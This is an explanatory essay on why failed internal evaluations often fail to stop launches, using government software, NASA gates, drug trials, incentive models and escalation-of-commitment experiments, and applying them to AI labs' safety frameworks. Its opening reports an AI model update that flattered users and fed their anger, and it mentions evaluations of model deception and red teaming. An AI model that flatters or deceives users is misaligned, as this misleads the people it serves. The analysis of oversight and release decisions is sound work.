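# Why negative internal evaluation results often fail to stop a deployment

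## How a test result is meant to reach a release decision

Organizations that build complicated products test them before putting them into use. Engineers try out a government computer system on sample cases, drug companies run clinical trials, and AI companies put a new model through sets of questions and tasks. A manager, an official or a board then makes the release decision, which is whether to launch or deploy the product, accept a delivered system, or approve a medicine for sale. A bad test result often fails to stop the release, or even to delay it until someone has repaired the fault. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company released in April 2025 although some of its expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because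 it flattered users and fed their anger and doubts.

A negative result is a documented test finding that a product fails a requirement or carries a risk its makers had not accepted. It requires both a measurement and a standard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) assigns the standard to risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and settles which of them an organization will accept, and the measurement to evaluation, which tests whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions. Without a standard, people can argue indefinitely about what a score means.

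### Five steps from test to release

Suppose a ministry has ordered a system to calculate welfare payments. The contract requires it to get 99 percent of payments right, but in a trial run it gets 94 percent right. The 99 percent figure is a threshold, a level of performance or risk fixed in advance that is supposed to trigger a set response. The process from trial run to first real payment has five steps: testers run the test, someone judges whether the result counts as a failure, someone reports it upward, a decision maker weighs it, and someone is supposed to record the decision. The result can lose its influence on the decision at any of these steps.

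Much depends on when the test takes place. If testers get the system a year before launch and report a score of 94 percent, the developers have time to find the errors. If they get it in the last two weeks, after the minister has announced the date, the same score means either a public delay or a faulty launch, so everyone involved has a reason to hope that the figure is wrong.

Someone then has to decide whether 94 percent is a failure. Even if it looks like one, the developers may point out that most of the errors came to a few cents, or that the sample held too many unusual households, and propose counting only the serious errors. These objections may well be correct, but they can also turn a failed test into a passed one without any change to the product. They are hardest to resist when nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as a failure.

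The report then goes up through people who shorten it. A forty-page account of which households would be paid the wrong amount becomes a paragraph for the program head and an amber square on the minister's slide. The minister may then believe that only minor defects remain. Some organizations provide a way around this. In a directive on space flight programs, issued in December 2024 and due to expire a year later, NASA (2024) let team members who could not support a decision raise a "Formal Dissent". The dissenter documented the disagreement, took it to at least two levels of management above the original decision, and could appeal as far as the head of the agency.

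Weighing usually happens at a gate, a scheduled point at which someone must decide whether a project proceeds, waits or stops. NASA calls its gates Key Decision Points, and at each one a designated official, the Decision Authority, determines whether the project is ready for its next phase. At a gate, the decision maker considers the test result alongside everything else that matters, such as the money already spent, the announced date, and perhaps an old payment system that is breaking down. An override is a decision to release despite a negative result that the decision maker knows about, as when the minister knows about the 94 percent and launches anyway. An override can be the right choice, for example if the old system gets only 90 percent of payments right.

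A waiver is narrower than an override. It is formal permission to proceed although a stated requirement is not met, and NASA's definition requires that permission to be documented. If the ministry's rules allow a board to set aside the 99 percent requirement, and the board does so in writing, the launch has a waiver as well as an override. A waiver records which requirement was relaxed and who relaxed it, whereas a minister can override a result just by saying "go ahead".

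The decision also has to be recorded. NASA requires a Decision Memorandum after each Key Decision Point, signed by all the parties with supporting responsibilities. For example, NASA expects its larger projects to budget for a 70 percent chance of finishing within cost and on schedule, and a Decision Authority who approves lower odds must justify this in the memorandum. El Filali and Bedar warn that without such records, accountability gives way to informal judgment and justification after the fact. In the payment system example, when the wrong payments reach the newspapers six months after launch, an investigator without a record may be unable to establish whether the minister ever saw the 94 percent figure.

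### Advisory and binding evaluations

The effect of a negative result on a release decision depends on whether the evaluation is advisory or binding. If it is advisory, the decision maker must receive the result but may disregard it. If it is binding, a negative result blocks release unless a defined authority lifts the block by a defined procedure. For example, the trial run would be binding under a rule that only the ministry's chief auditor may approve a launch below 99 percent, even if the auditor sometimes approved one.

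The same organization can treat some objections as binding and others as advisory. NASA appoints "Technical Authorities" in engineering, safety and medicine, and funds them separately from the programs they oversee. The responsible Technical Authorities must formally concur with any decision that involves remaining risk to safety or mission success, so their refusal is close to binding. But when a Technical Authority and a program manager disagree over a proposed action and take the dispute to their superiors, the directive lets the manager proceed "at risk" before it is resolved, if that seems best for the program, which makes the objection advisory in the meantime. The next level of management must be informed.

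### Who holds the decision

In a government program, the decision usually belongs to a named official, who may be a program head, a minister, or the chair of a board that accepts the finished system. In American defense purchasing, this person is called the Milestone Decision Authority. According to *Milestone Decision Authority (MDA)*, a guide by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, this official approves a program's entry into each new phase and also answers to higher authority for its cost, schedule and performance. The same person therefore has to act on bad test results and explain the resulting delays. One safeguard is to set the conditions well before the final test results are available. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university, officials record the technical criteria for starting production or fielding in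 a memorandum when full development begins. At NASA, the Associate Administrator is the Decision Authority for the most important projects, and the heads of the mission directorates decide on the rest.

The company that develops a drug pays for its trials and decides after each round whether to run a larger trial, stop, or apply for permission to sell the drug. Until it applies, a disappointing trial is often only advisory, because the company can interpret the data more favorably and continue. But a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, decides whether to approve the drug for marketing and can refuse.

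An AI company's leadership decides whether to release a model. Large AI developers have limited their own discretion to some extent with safety frameworks, published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on risk assessments and the deployment plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a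 body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Some legal duties now apply alongside these policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it linked to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. In it, the company commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards bring the risk down. If it finds the risk acceptable, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might no longer hold. OpenAI describes no step at which a regulator must approve a model before launch. *Anthropic's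 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, traces both sets of rules, and New York's RAISE Act, partly to frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. El Filali and Bedar note that the EU act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardized, state-of-the-art methods, but offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

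OpenAI's written commitment rules out deploying a model that poses too much risk. But the company, which wants to release the model, also decides how much risk is too much and whether a given model exceeds that limit. The strength of the commitment therefore depends heavily on what the tests can establish.

### What AI evaluations measure

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The ones that matter most for safety test for dangerous skills, so a high score may be a negative result. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, a model crosses one threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and it then needs strong safeguards before release.

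Behavioral evaluations measure what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A model may be able to deceive but seldom do it, or may flatter its users constantly without any special skill. Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model hold up under attack. They rely heavily on red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully.

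These kinds of test can carry different weight. By OpenAI's account of its reviews in spring 2025, some safety evaluations could block a launch, and most of those covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured deception and hallucination (made-up facts in a model's output), but it used those results mainly to track progress, and a poor result generally could not stop a launch. Experienced staff also spent time with each new model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", and a small share of users tried it in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one in real use.

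Few AI evaluations end in a plain pass or fail like the payment system's. Evaluators can't let a novice build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they measure proxies, such as answers to laboratory troubleshooting questions, and infer the risk from those. The score also depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities. Better prompts or software tools may reveal abilities that the test missed, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but the opposite result does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic goes further and writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has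 passed a risk threshold, and it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe.

A typical negative result in this field is therefore a statement of doubt. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded after internal tests and expert assessments that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Such doubt leaves room for judgment. A company can be cautious and treat a threshold as crossed on incomplete evidence, as OpenAI reports having done, but a company under pressure can just as easily decide that the evidence of danger is incomplete. The developers in the welfare payments case had to explain away a number, whereas for an AI model there may be no number that would settle the question, even if everyone were candid.

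### Missed, unreported and overridden

After a bad release, people often blame "the testing", which can mean any of three things. One is that the test may have missed the problem. If the ministry had tested its payment system on last year's benefit rules, the system might have scored 99.5 percent and then failed in its first week. AI tests are prone to this. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that organizations adopting AI tools often rely on scores that look rigorous but give only weak guidance about their intended use. Better tests are the remedy for a missed problem, but a missed problem produces no negative result, so it does not help explain why negative results fail to stop a release.

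A result goes unreported when the testers record 94 percent but the minister never sees the figure, or sees only an amber square. More testing would not help, because someone in the organization already has the answer. A result is overridden when the minister reads 94 percent, understands it and launches anyway. Better tests or reporting would not change that outcome, but a rule about who may launch below 99 percent might.

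It can be hard to tell an unreported result from an overridden one. A minister who has made it known that bad news is unwelcome may never see the 94 percent figure and can truthfully deny knowing about it, while staff who saw it may remember mentioning it. Unless someone kept a record at the gate, an investigator has little evidence besides those recollections.

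## When a failed test should stop a release, and how incentives move the line

Launching the 94 percent payment system is a sensible override if the old one is worse. To tell sensible overrides from bad ones, we need three quantities: the benefit B of releasing the product, the harm H if it turns out to be unsafe, and the probability p that it is unsafe. B and H cover everyone's gains and losses, compared with what would happen without the release. An impartial decision maker, who counts a loss the same whoever suffers it, releases the product only if

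B > p × H

The break-even probability of harm is therefore B/H, the benefit divided by the harm. If the harm would be five times the benefit, the decision maker can accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

A test result changes the decision by changing p. Suppose that 10 percent of products of this kind are unsafe, and that the test fails 80 percent of the unsafe ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 such products, 80 of the 100 unsafe ones fail, and so do 90 of the 900 safe ones. For a product that fails, p is therefore 80/170, or about 47 percent. The expected harm is then more than twice the benefit, so the release should stop, even though the product is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe and a developer who says the test is probably wrong is correct.

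Now suppose the manager in charge began 98 percent sure that the product was safe. With the same test and the same error rates, p comes to 0.016/0.114, or about 14 percent, and the manager releases. The manager can reach this decision honestly and with correct arithmetic. A failed test multiplies the odds that the product is unsafe by eight, whatever they were before. At these stakes, a manager will stop the release after a failed test only if they began with more than about a 3 percent probability that the product was unsafe.

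Much then depends on where the 98 percent came from. Earlier trials of the same product would justify such confidence, but having designed the product would not. The problem is worse when the test's error rates are unknown. OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, but this finding doesn't include a figure for p, and two honest people could estimate it at 2 percent or 20 percent.

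Another manager might accept the 47 percent estimate but get all the credit for a launch and bear only a fifth of any harm, with customers bearing the rest. This manager's expected harm is 0.47 against a benefit of 1, so the manager releases the product. The manager would have to bear more than two-fifths of the harm before a 47 percent risk justified stopping. Bearing only part of the harm does not distort the decision if the manager gets the same share of the benefit.

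The confident manager and the insulated manager look the same from outside, since both released after a failed test, but they respond differently to more evidence. If the product fails a second, independent test, the confident manager's estimate rises from 14 to about 57 percent, and the manager stops the release. The insulated manager will release at any risk short of certainty, so further tests won't change the decision. Only giving the manager more to lose, or letting someone else decide, would help.

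Often the product could be repaired before release, an option the rule above also leaves out. Suppose a repair would remove the danger, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth. Waiting is then worth 0.8 and releasing now is worth 1 − 5p, so releasing now is better only if p is below 4 percent. Even the confident manager, at 14 percent, should wait. Overrides are easiest to justify when no practical repair exists, or when delay does damage, as it does if the old payment system is breaking down.

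### When managers gain from going on

Researchers can use drug development to check whether private stakes affect such decisions, because many companies take their products through the same sequence of trials. Small Phase I trials test mainly for safety. Larger Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials can involve several thousand patients.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, modeled a company's decision whether to continue after Phase I. Let X be the value of the drug if Phase II succeeds, p₂ the probability of that success, I₂ the cost of the Phase II trial, and A the amount the company could recover by giving up now. The company should go ahead if

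p₂X − I₂ ≥ A

Managers of a company with only one drug have something further at stake. If they stop, the company may close, or it may start on another drug that they know less about, and either way much of their expertise loses its value. Guedj and Scharfstein call what the managers gain by continuing their private benefit, b. The managers therefore go ahead if

p₂X − I₂ + b ≥ A

In an invented example, the drug would be worth $200 million if it succeeded, the trial costs $24 million, and a buyer would pay $6 million for the compound today. The company should go ahead if the chance of success is at least 15 percent. If keeping the project alive is worth $14 million to the managers, they will go ahead if the chance is at least 8 percent. At 10 percent, they will run the trial and lose $4 million on average, when a sale would have brought in $6 million. This leaves the shareholders $10 million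 worse off on average, even though the managers read every result correctly.

A shortage of cash can restrain them. A company with $3 million in the bank would have to raise the other $21 million from investors, who would refuse because they could expect only $20 million back. A company with $30 million would not need to raise money from investors.

Senior managers in a large company choose among many drugs. They may enjoy running projects just as much, but they gain no more from one drug than from another, so they have little reason to favor a weak one. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected "early-stage" companies to start more Phase II trials than "mature" ones and to get worse results from them. They tested this on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies put into clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, counting a company as early-stage if its annual revenue was $30 million or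 less.

| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Early-stage, all | 96 | 59 (61.4%) | 8 (13.6%) |
| Early-stage, cash under $30 million | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Tumors shrank in 12 percent of patients on average in the mature companies' Phase II trials, compared with 6 percent in the early-stage companies' trials and 4 percent in trials by the early-stage companies with more cash. The Food and Drug Administration eventually approved 28.6 percent of the mature companies' drugs that had entered Phase II within two years, and 8.5 percent of the early-stage companies' drugs that had done so.

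These results fit the model well, especially the finding on cash, but they are indirect evidence about overrides. Guedj and Scharfstein inferred from the later failures that the drugs had been unpromising. They did not observe managers going ahead after a bad Phase I result. Tumor response in Phase I had no statistically significant effect on whether a company moved to Phase II, so managers may often have had no clear warning to ignore. The most striking figure, 3.2 percent, is based on one drug out of 31.

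Early-stage companies took 8 of their 96 original drugs (8 percent) into Phase III on schedule, compared with 22 of 139 (16 percent) for mature companies. A lower standard cannot explain this gap by itself. A company that lowers its standard adds weak drugs to Phase II without losing any strong ones, so it should take at least as large a share of its original drugs into Phase III. The numbers are small, but they suggest that early-stage companies also had weaker drugs to begin with, ran their trials less well, or could not afford Phase III. In an earlier sample from large companies, a Phase III trial cost $86 million on average.

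Experience is the main rival explanation. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, whose work Guedj and Scharfstein discuss, had found a similar but weaker pattern among small and large companies, and concluded that companies learn to manage trials by running them. Inexperience could explain poor Phase II results, but it does not obviously explain why the companies with more cash did worse than those with less. One possible reason, Guedj and Scharfstein suggest, is that companies may raise more money when investors value the whole industry highly, and investors may also be less choosy at such times.

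Guedj and Scharfstein also found little sign that early-stage companies were accepting worse odds in pursuit of more valuable drugs, which might have justified the risk. Controlling for market size and drug novelty hardly changed the gap in Phase II entry. The seven drugs that early-stage companies launched earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs, although seven is a small sample and large companies have larger sales forces.

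Mature companies also sometimes stop drug projects for reasons other than weak science. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, stresses that companies choose which compounds to advance partly on commercial grounds, such as the expected profitability of the market. Some of the drugs that mature companies dropped may therefore have worked well.

Even if b is real, it may reflect over-optimism about the project rather than selfishness, as Guedj and Scharfstein note. In their data, managers who are protecting their jobs are indistinguishable from managers who sincerely overrate their drug, just as the insulated and the confident manager looked alike from outside.

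In either case, under the model, the decision is better made by someone who has other projects to choose from. Having a partner with money in the project does not seem to be enough. Of the early-stage companies' drugs, 62.5 percent were in alliances, typically with a large pharmaceutical company that helped pay for the trials, and these drugs entered Phase II at about the same rate as the others. Handing over the decision also has a drawback, because scientists who sell a discovery to a large company give up control of later advances and probably much of the reward for them. Founding a company gives them a strong incentive to discover drugs, but also to keep testing the ones that don't work.

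### Paying managers to stop

A company could instead let the manager decide and pay them for stopping. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, argue that this creates a conflict the company cannot fully resolve, because the manager knows more than the company about the product's prospects and the company also needs the manager to work hard.

An invented example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose that developing a product properly takes effort that the manager values at $30,000, and that the company cannot see whether the manager makes that effort. A manager who does learns whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. The product has an 80 percent chance of success if demand is strong and a 20 percent chance if it is weak. If the manager makes no effort, the product has no chance of success.

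At first, the company pays a bonus only for success. A manager who works succeeds half the time overall, so a bonus of $60,000 is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. But when demand is weak, the manager still continues, because continuing gives a 20 percent chance of the bonus, worth $12,000 on average, and stopping earns nothing.

The company then offers $12,000 for stopping. This removes the reason to press on, but also the reason to work. *Deadlines in Product Development* (Zhang, 2015) explains that managers can do nothing, claim that the project is bad, and collect the reward. An idle manager gets $12,000 for certain, while a hardworking one earns $30,000 on average, all of which is offset by the cost of the effort.

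To restore the incentive to work, the company has to raise the success bonus, and it must then raise the payment for stopping too, because pressing on has become more attractive. The two payments balance at $100,000 for success and $20,000 for stopping. The manager's average pay rises from $30,000 to $50,000, but the company avoids continuing with weak products, which it would otherwise do half the time. The extra pay is worthwhile only if continuing with a weak product would lose more than $40,000 on average. Otherwise the company does better to let weak products continue. Simester and Zhang describe this choice between paying a still larger bonus for success and accepting some investment in products that few people will buy.

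The argument is weaker when the stakes are high. If a bad product could cost the company $50 million, paying the manager an extra $20,000 to be candid would be cheap, and so would paying a whole team. Zhang replies that pay does matter to many companies, and cites a 2012 industry survey in which they listed the total cost of development among their most important measures. Still, the cost of bonuses is unlikely to explain a release that put hundreds of times as much at risk. It becomes a better explanation if most of the harm falls on outsiders, because a company that expects to pay for only a small part of the damage has less to gain from a manager's honesty and may not think it worth paying for.

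Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, had already analyzed a closely related problem, and traced the difficulty of getting candid reports to cancellation itself. Once a company cancels a project, nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded, so the company loses its best evidence of how well the manager worked. If the company uses a warning only to prepare for failure, for example by licensing a substitute technology, the project still runs its course. The company keeps that evidence and pays nothing extra for the warning. The same logic makes candor easier to get in an advisory evaluation than in a binding one, at least when the people reporting the result also built the product.

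In Levitt and Snyder's model, the best contract pays managers most for success, less for admitting that a project should stop, and least for a failure they did not warn about. The company also does better if it promises to let some projects run even when it expects them to lose money. For example, a project that would gain or lose the same amount breaks even at a 50 percent chance of success. Canceling it at 49 percent would save the company almost nothing, and the resulting drop in the manager's incentive to work would cost more than that. The company has to keep its promise, because if managers expect it to cancel every project below 50 percent, the pay needed to get both effort and honest warnings can become so high that the company prefers not to ask for warnings. Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test these predictions.

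They suggest relying on people who had no part in the work. An independent auditor has no reason to hide bad news, at least until it exposes a mistake in one of the auditor's own earlier audits.

With a hard deadline, a company commits in advance to ending development on a fixed date if the project has not succeeded, so nobody has to admit that the project is bad. Zhang studied such deadlines mainly as a cure for procrastination. An announced launch date does the opposite, giving people a reason to release a product whatever its condition. Hard deadlines also end some projects worth finishing. The 105 people with product development experience whom Zhang surveyed tended to agree that this happens. The company will also be tempted to extend the deadline for a promising project, so it has to make deadlines difficult to change. Zhang gives the example of Lego, which put the dates of its development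 gates into company guidelines that were laborious to revise.

Some companies use praise rather than money to reward people for stopping a project. In *Celebrating Failure*, Sabel, Gerstel and Wöhrmann tested such awards in an online experiment where participants managed an imaginary project that began to fail. Participants were less inclined to continue when offered an award for ending failing projects, but not when the award emphasized taking risks. The award was worth ten cents, and the researchers gave participants who were not offered one an equally profitable alternative to the failing project, so money did not explain the difference.

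## Why decision makers persist after bad results

Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing a chosen course after evidence shows that stopping would be better. Managers can do this even when they have little to gain from the project. Private benefits such as a job or a bonus can strengthen this tendency, but people also show it in experiments where none of their own money is at stake.

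Persisting after bad news can be the right decision. Suppose a project has cost $9 million, needs another $1 million, and will then bring in $2 million. The company should never have started it but should now finish it, because the $9 million is gone either way. To show escalation, researchers therefore have to show that continuing is worse than stopping when only future costs and returns are counted. Critics complained that many early experiments did not do this.

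### Responsibility or belief

The usual explanation, which goes back to Barry Staw's work in the 1970s, is that people persist to justify their past decisions. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) asked whether this explanation was sufficient. They sorted the existing explanations into three ways a bad result can fail to change a decision.

In "decision involvement inertia", people understand the bad result but are reluctant to reverse a decision they made themselves. They may fear losing face or dread having to justify the change. They may also compare the new forecast with the original and see stopping as accepting a loss, and people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss.

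"Decision involvement distortion" occurs when people interpret a result differently because they made the decision. An official who approved the welfare payment system might sincerely come to believe that the trial run with the 94 percent score had used an unfair sample.

"Belief inertia distortion" can also affect people who were not responsible for the decision. An adviser who liked the original proposal for the payment system but never approved it may judge the 94 percent result too favorably.

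The remedy depends on why decision makers persist. If they persist because they are responsible for the earlier decision, the organization can give the later one to a colleague who had no part in it. If they persist because they believe in the project, that colleague must also be someone who never believed in it, and such a person may be hard to find in an organization that has spent two years promoting it.

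### The valve experiment

To separate the routes, the researchers gave 142 people a written case about the Quality Valve Company. About two-thirds were full-time MBA students, and the rest were midlevel managers taking an executive MBA. The company was deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery and launch an improved emissions valve for large trucks. An analyst's report predicted a profit and estimated how much it depended on each of three uncertainties: 70 percent on the valve's market share, 22 percent on the main competitor's response, and 8 percent on the growth of the market.

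The researchers gave 98 participants responsibility for the launch decision. These participants learned that a successful launch would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who chose to launch became the valve's brand manager. The other 44 only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision. In the scenario, they then worked on something else for two years. The researchers also varied how favorable the first report was and how bad the later news was.

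After the two imaginary years, the remaining participants had to decide whether to keep the valve. Its market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The market had grown faster than expected, and the sales force was happy with the product. But the analyst now valued the future profits at substantially less than the guaranteed sum the company would get by withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. On the stated figures, stopping was the better choice in every version of the case. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that all 20 academic experts who were shown the financial information from an earlier version chose to stop.

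The analysis excluded seven participants who had declined to launch the valve and five in the low-responsibility group whose forecasts were so poor that they would presumably have declined too. Sixty-eight of the remaining 130 (52 percent) kept the valve.

Participants who had decided to launch the valve were more likely to keep it. But once the researchers controlled for how favorably each person now rated the project, responsibility for the launch no longer had a statistically significant direct effect (p = 0.12). The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they revised their beliefs. People with little responsibility who had formed a good opinion of the valve behaved the same way as those who had launched it.

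### How an early opinion survives bad news

The researchers asked participants to rate the three uncertainties before and after the bad news, and modeled each new rating as

new rating = a × new information + b × old rating of the same factor + c × initial opinion of the whole project

A positive a or b is reasonable, because a sensible person combines new evidence with what they already knew. But c should be zero, because someone who liked the valve in general has no more reason than a skeptic to see a given market share as good news. Yet c was positive and statistically significant for market share (0.72) and market growth (0.27). It was close to zero for the competitor's response, about which participants received no news. The estimate for market share, the factor that mattered most, is imprecise, with a 95 percent margin of error slightly larger than the estimate.

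Participants also changed how important they considered each factor, although nothing in the second report gave them a reason to. They showed importance by dividing 100 points among the three factors. For each point that a factor's rating rose or fell on a nine-point scale, its importance moved in the same direction by about 2.2 of the 100 points. Other things being equal, someone whose rating of the market share fell by three points would also give it nearly seven fewer points for importance.

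When participants then formed a new overall opinion, they seem to have counted their early optimism twice. They could reasonably have adjusted their old overall opinion for the news or built a new one from their revised ratings. But the old opinion and the revised ratings both had significant effects on the new opinion, and participants' initial liking for the valve had already made those ratings more favorable.

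With honest confidence alone, the manager who began 98 percent sure that a product was safe would still have stopped after a second failed test, because each failure multiplied the odds of danger by eight. But if the manager's good opinion of the product also biases how they read each test, so that a failure only triples the odds, they would estimate the danger at about 16 percent after two failures. That is below the 20 percent limit, so they would deploy the product. Further tests help much less when the person reading them discounts each one.

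The experiment's evidence that beliefs matter is stronger than its evidence that responsibility doesn't. Even after the researchers controlled for beliefs, their best estimate was that responsibility roughly doubled the odds of keeping the valve, but with only 39 people left in the low-responsibility group, the data are compatible with anything from a small reduction in the odds to a sixfold increase. The results also don't explain how responsibility made people more likely to continue, because the researchers found no significant effect through either of the routes they tested. Perhaps those tests were too weak, or perhaps making the launch decision had raised people's opinion of the valve before any bad news arrived. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017), written by two of the three researchers and another colleague, describes the link between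 early involvement and escalation as a robust finding in the field. The 2006 experiment does show that people can escalate without having made the original decision, though even its low-responsibility group had studied the proposal and given an opinion on it.

### Stopping rules and new decision makers

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, had already tested five remedies on senior executives, using an earlier version of the valve case. Better information did little to reduce escalation. Having executives write their own stopping rule at launch did not help much either, and some ignored the rule when the time came. It worked better to commit executives to a rule that had been set for them, and slightly better still to bring in a new decision maker when it was time to decide whether to stop.

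Neither removed the bias. In the control condition, 14 of 41 executives (34 percent) kept the product, compared with 45 to 100 percent in the other conditions. Since some executives in the control condition also kept the product, not everyone who continues should be treated as a case of escalation. Some people may distrust the analyst or like a gamble, and they would keep the product under any procedure.

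The weakness of self-written rules matters for AI companies because they write many of their own safety thresholds. People's strong attachment to goals they chose themselves may be one reason such rules are weak. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reviews two experiments from 2024 in which escalation was highest when people had set the goal themselves, lower when someone had assigned it to them, and lowest when they had inherited it. Responsibility for the project did not explain the difference.

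But a rule imposed by someone else can also backfire. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students another version of the valve case and told half of them that the valve's market share had to be at least 25 percent. The share was 25.25 percent after one year and 23.75 percent after two. Students who knew about the minimum were more likely to keep the failing product than students who did not. Among those who had not been responsible for the launch, knowing about the minimum made the results look less bad (4.64 against 5.44 on a nine-point scale) and the company's objective more attainable (5.57 against 4.53).

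Liang attributes the result to the minimum becoming a target. In this account, students who weren't given a minimum compared 23.75 percent with the company's original hopes, while those who were given one saw a product that had almost reached it, and people try harder when a goal seems close. Developers whose payment system scored 98.5 percent against a requirement of 99 might feel the same way. The result conflicts less with the 1997 experiment than it seems to, because Liang's case stated a minimum but let the students decide what to do about it, whereas the executives in the 1997 experiment had committed in advance to following theirs.

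New decision makers have a mixed record too. In Liang's experiment, they were more likely than the original ones to stop the product when there was no minimum, but they were still swayed by a near miss. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on commercial lending in which changing the decision maker reduced escalation without eliminating it. A paper on *vicarious entrapment* gives a political example. Lyndon Johnson inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, and near the end of Johnson's presidency there were 537,000. Many political pressures contributed to that increase, so it is weak evidence about psychology, but it illustrates how a successor can take over a predecessor's commitments. If early beliefs drive escalation, a new minister who learns about the payment system from the team that built it may adopt the team's beliefs and persist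 for the same reason.

In some circumstances, it may even be better to keep the original decision maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin framed the first assessment of a project in terms of real options, an approach that treats an early investment as buying the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. People who had made the first assessment this way saw later bad news about the key events as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. In the valve experiment, by contrast, people played down the importance of whatever had gone badly.

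It isn't obvious why the options format should work when self-written stopping rules mostly failed. It may help that the format makes stopping a normal part of the plan from the beginning, whereas a stopping rule adds a limit to a plan for success. Whatever the reason, the advice to replace the decision maker depends on how the organization framed the project at the start. Replacement still looks sensible where the original team presented the project as a sure thing.

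Decision makers' past mistakes on other projects can also affect whether they persist. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers and compared the effects of having continued a project that failed and having dropped one that turned out to be promising. Managers who had continued a failure expected to feel more regret about doing so again. This made them less likely to persist with a failing project, but only if they were not strongly focused on duties and avoiding losses. Managers who had dropped a promising project expected more regret about stopping the next one, and those strongly focused on gains became more likely to persist. A company that held back a product and then watched a competitor succeed with a similar one may therefore be less willing to hold back the next.

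All these experiments used written cases, in which participants lost nothing if they chose badly. Having real careers and budgets at stake would probably make it harder to stop, although real money might also make people read the figures more carefully. The losses in the cases were also commercial, and people may be more cautious about a product that could injure someone than about a valve that sells poorly. But a safety evaluation is easier to interpret optimistically than the valve case, where dollar figures showed which choice was better.

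### When gates help a weak project survive

Many companies try to limit escalation by dividing development into stages with a gate after each one, so that they commit only a little money at a time. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied this process at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. At each gate, managers could compare a project with its business case, the forecast of costs and sales that justified it. Klingebiel and Esser found that projects could escalate through the gates anyway.

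At the early gates, there was too much uncertainty for anyone to disprove a business case. If a team forecasts that a phone will sell two million units three years from now, a skeptic can offer little more than another guess. Better information became available later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the phone, which discouraged them from updating the forecast. A project could therefore pass the later gates without anyone having checked its business case against the new information.

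Some teams did revise their business cases downward, but that seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser connect this with the extra attention such projects received within the company. Senior managers who take an interest in a struggling project may look for ways to rescue it, and may become attached to it themselves. Teams may also have been readier to admit bad news when they knew their project was too important to cancel, in which case the attention would not be the cause. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company, which makes the patterns less likely to be specific to Sony Ericsson, but two companies are still a small basis for a general rule about gates.

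People also focus on finishing in government and business software projects. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, a 2000 study of information technology projects found that the best explanation for escalation was a "completion effect", in which people substitute the goal of completing the project for the goal of getting a good return from it. This effect can also lead people to discount test results. The payment system's developers can dismiss a poor score in the first year because the software is unfinished, and in the last month they can treat a poor score as an obstacle to finishing it.

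## How warnings weaken between testers and decision makers

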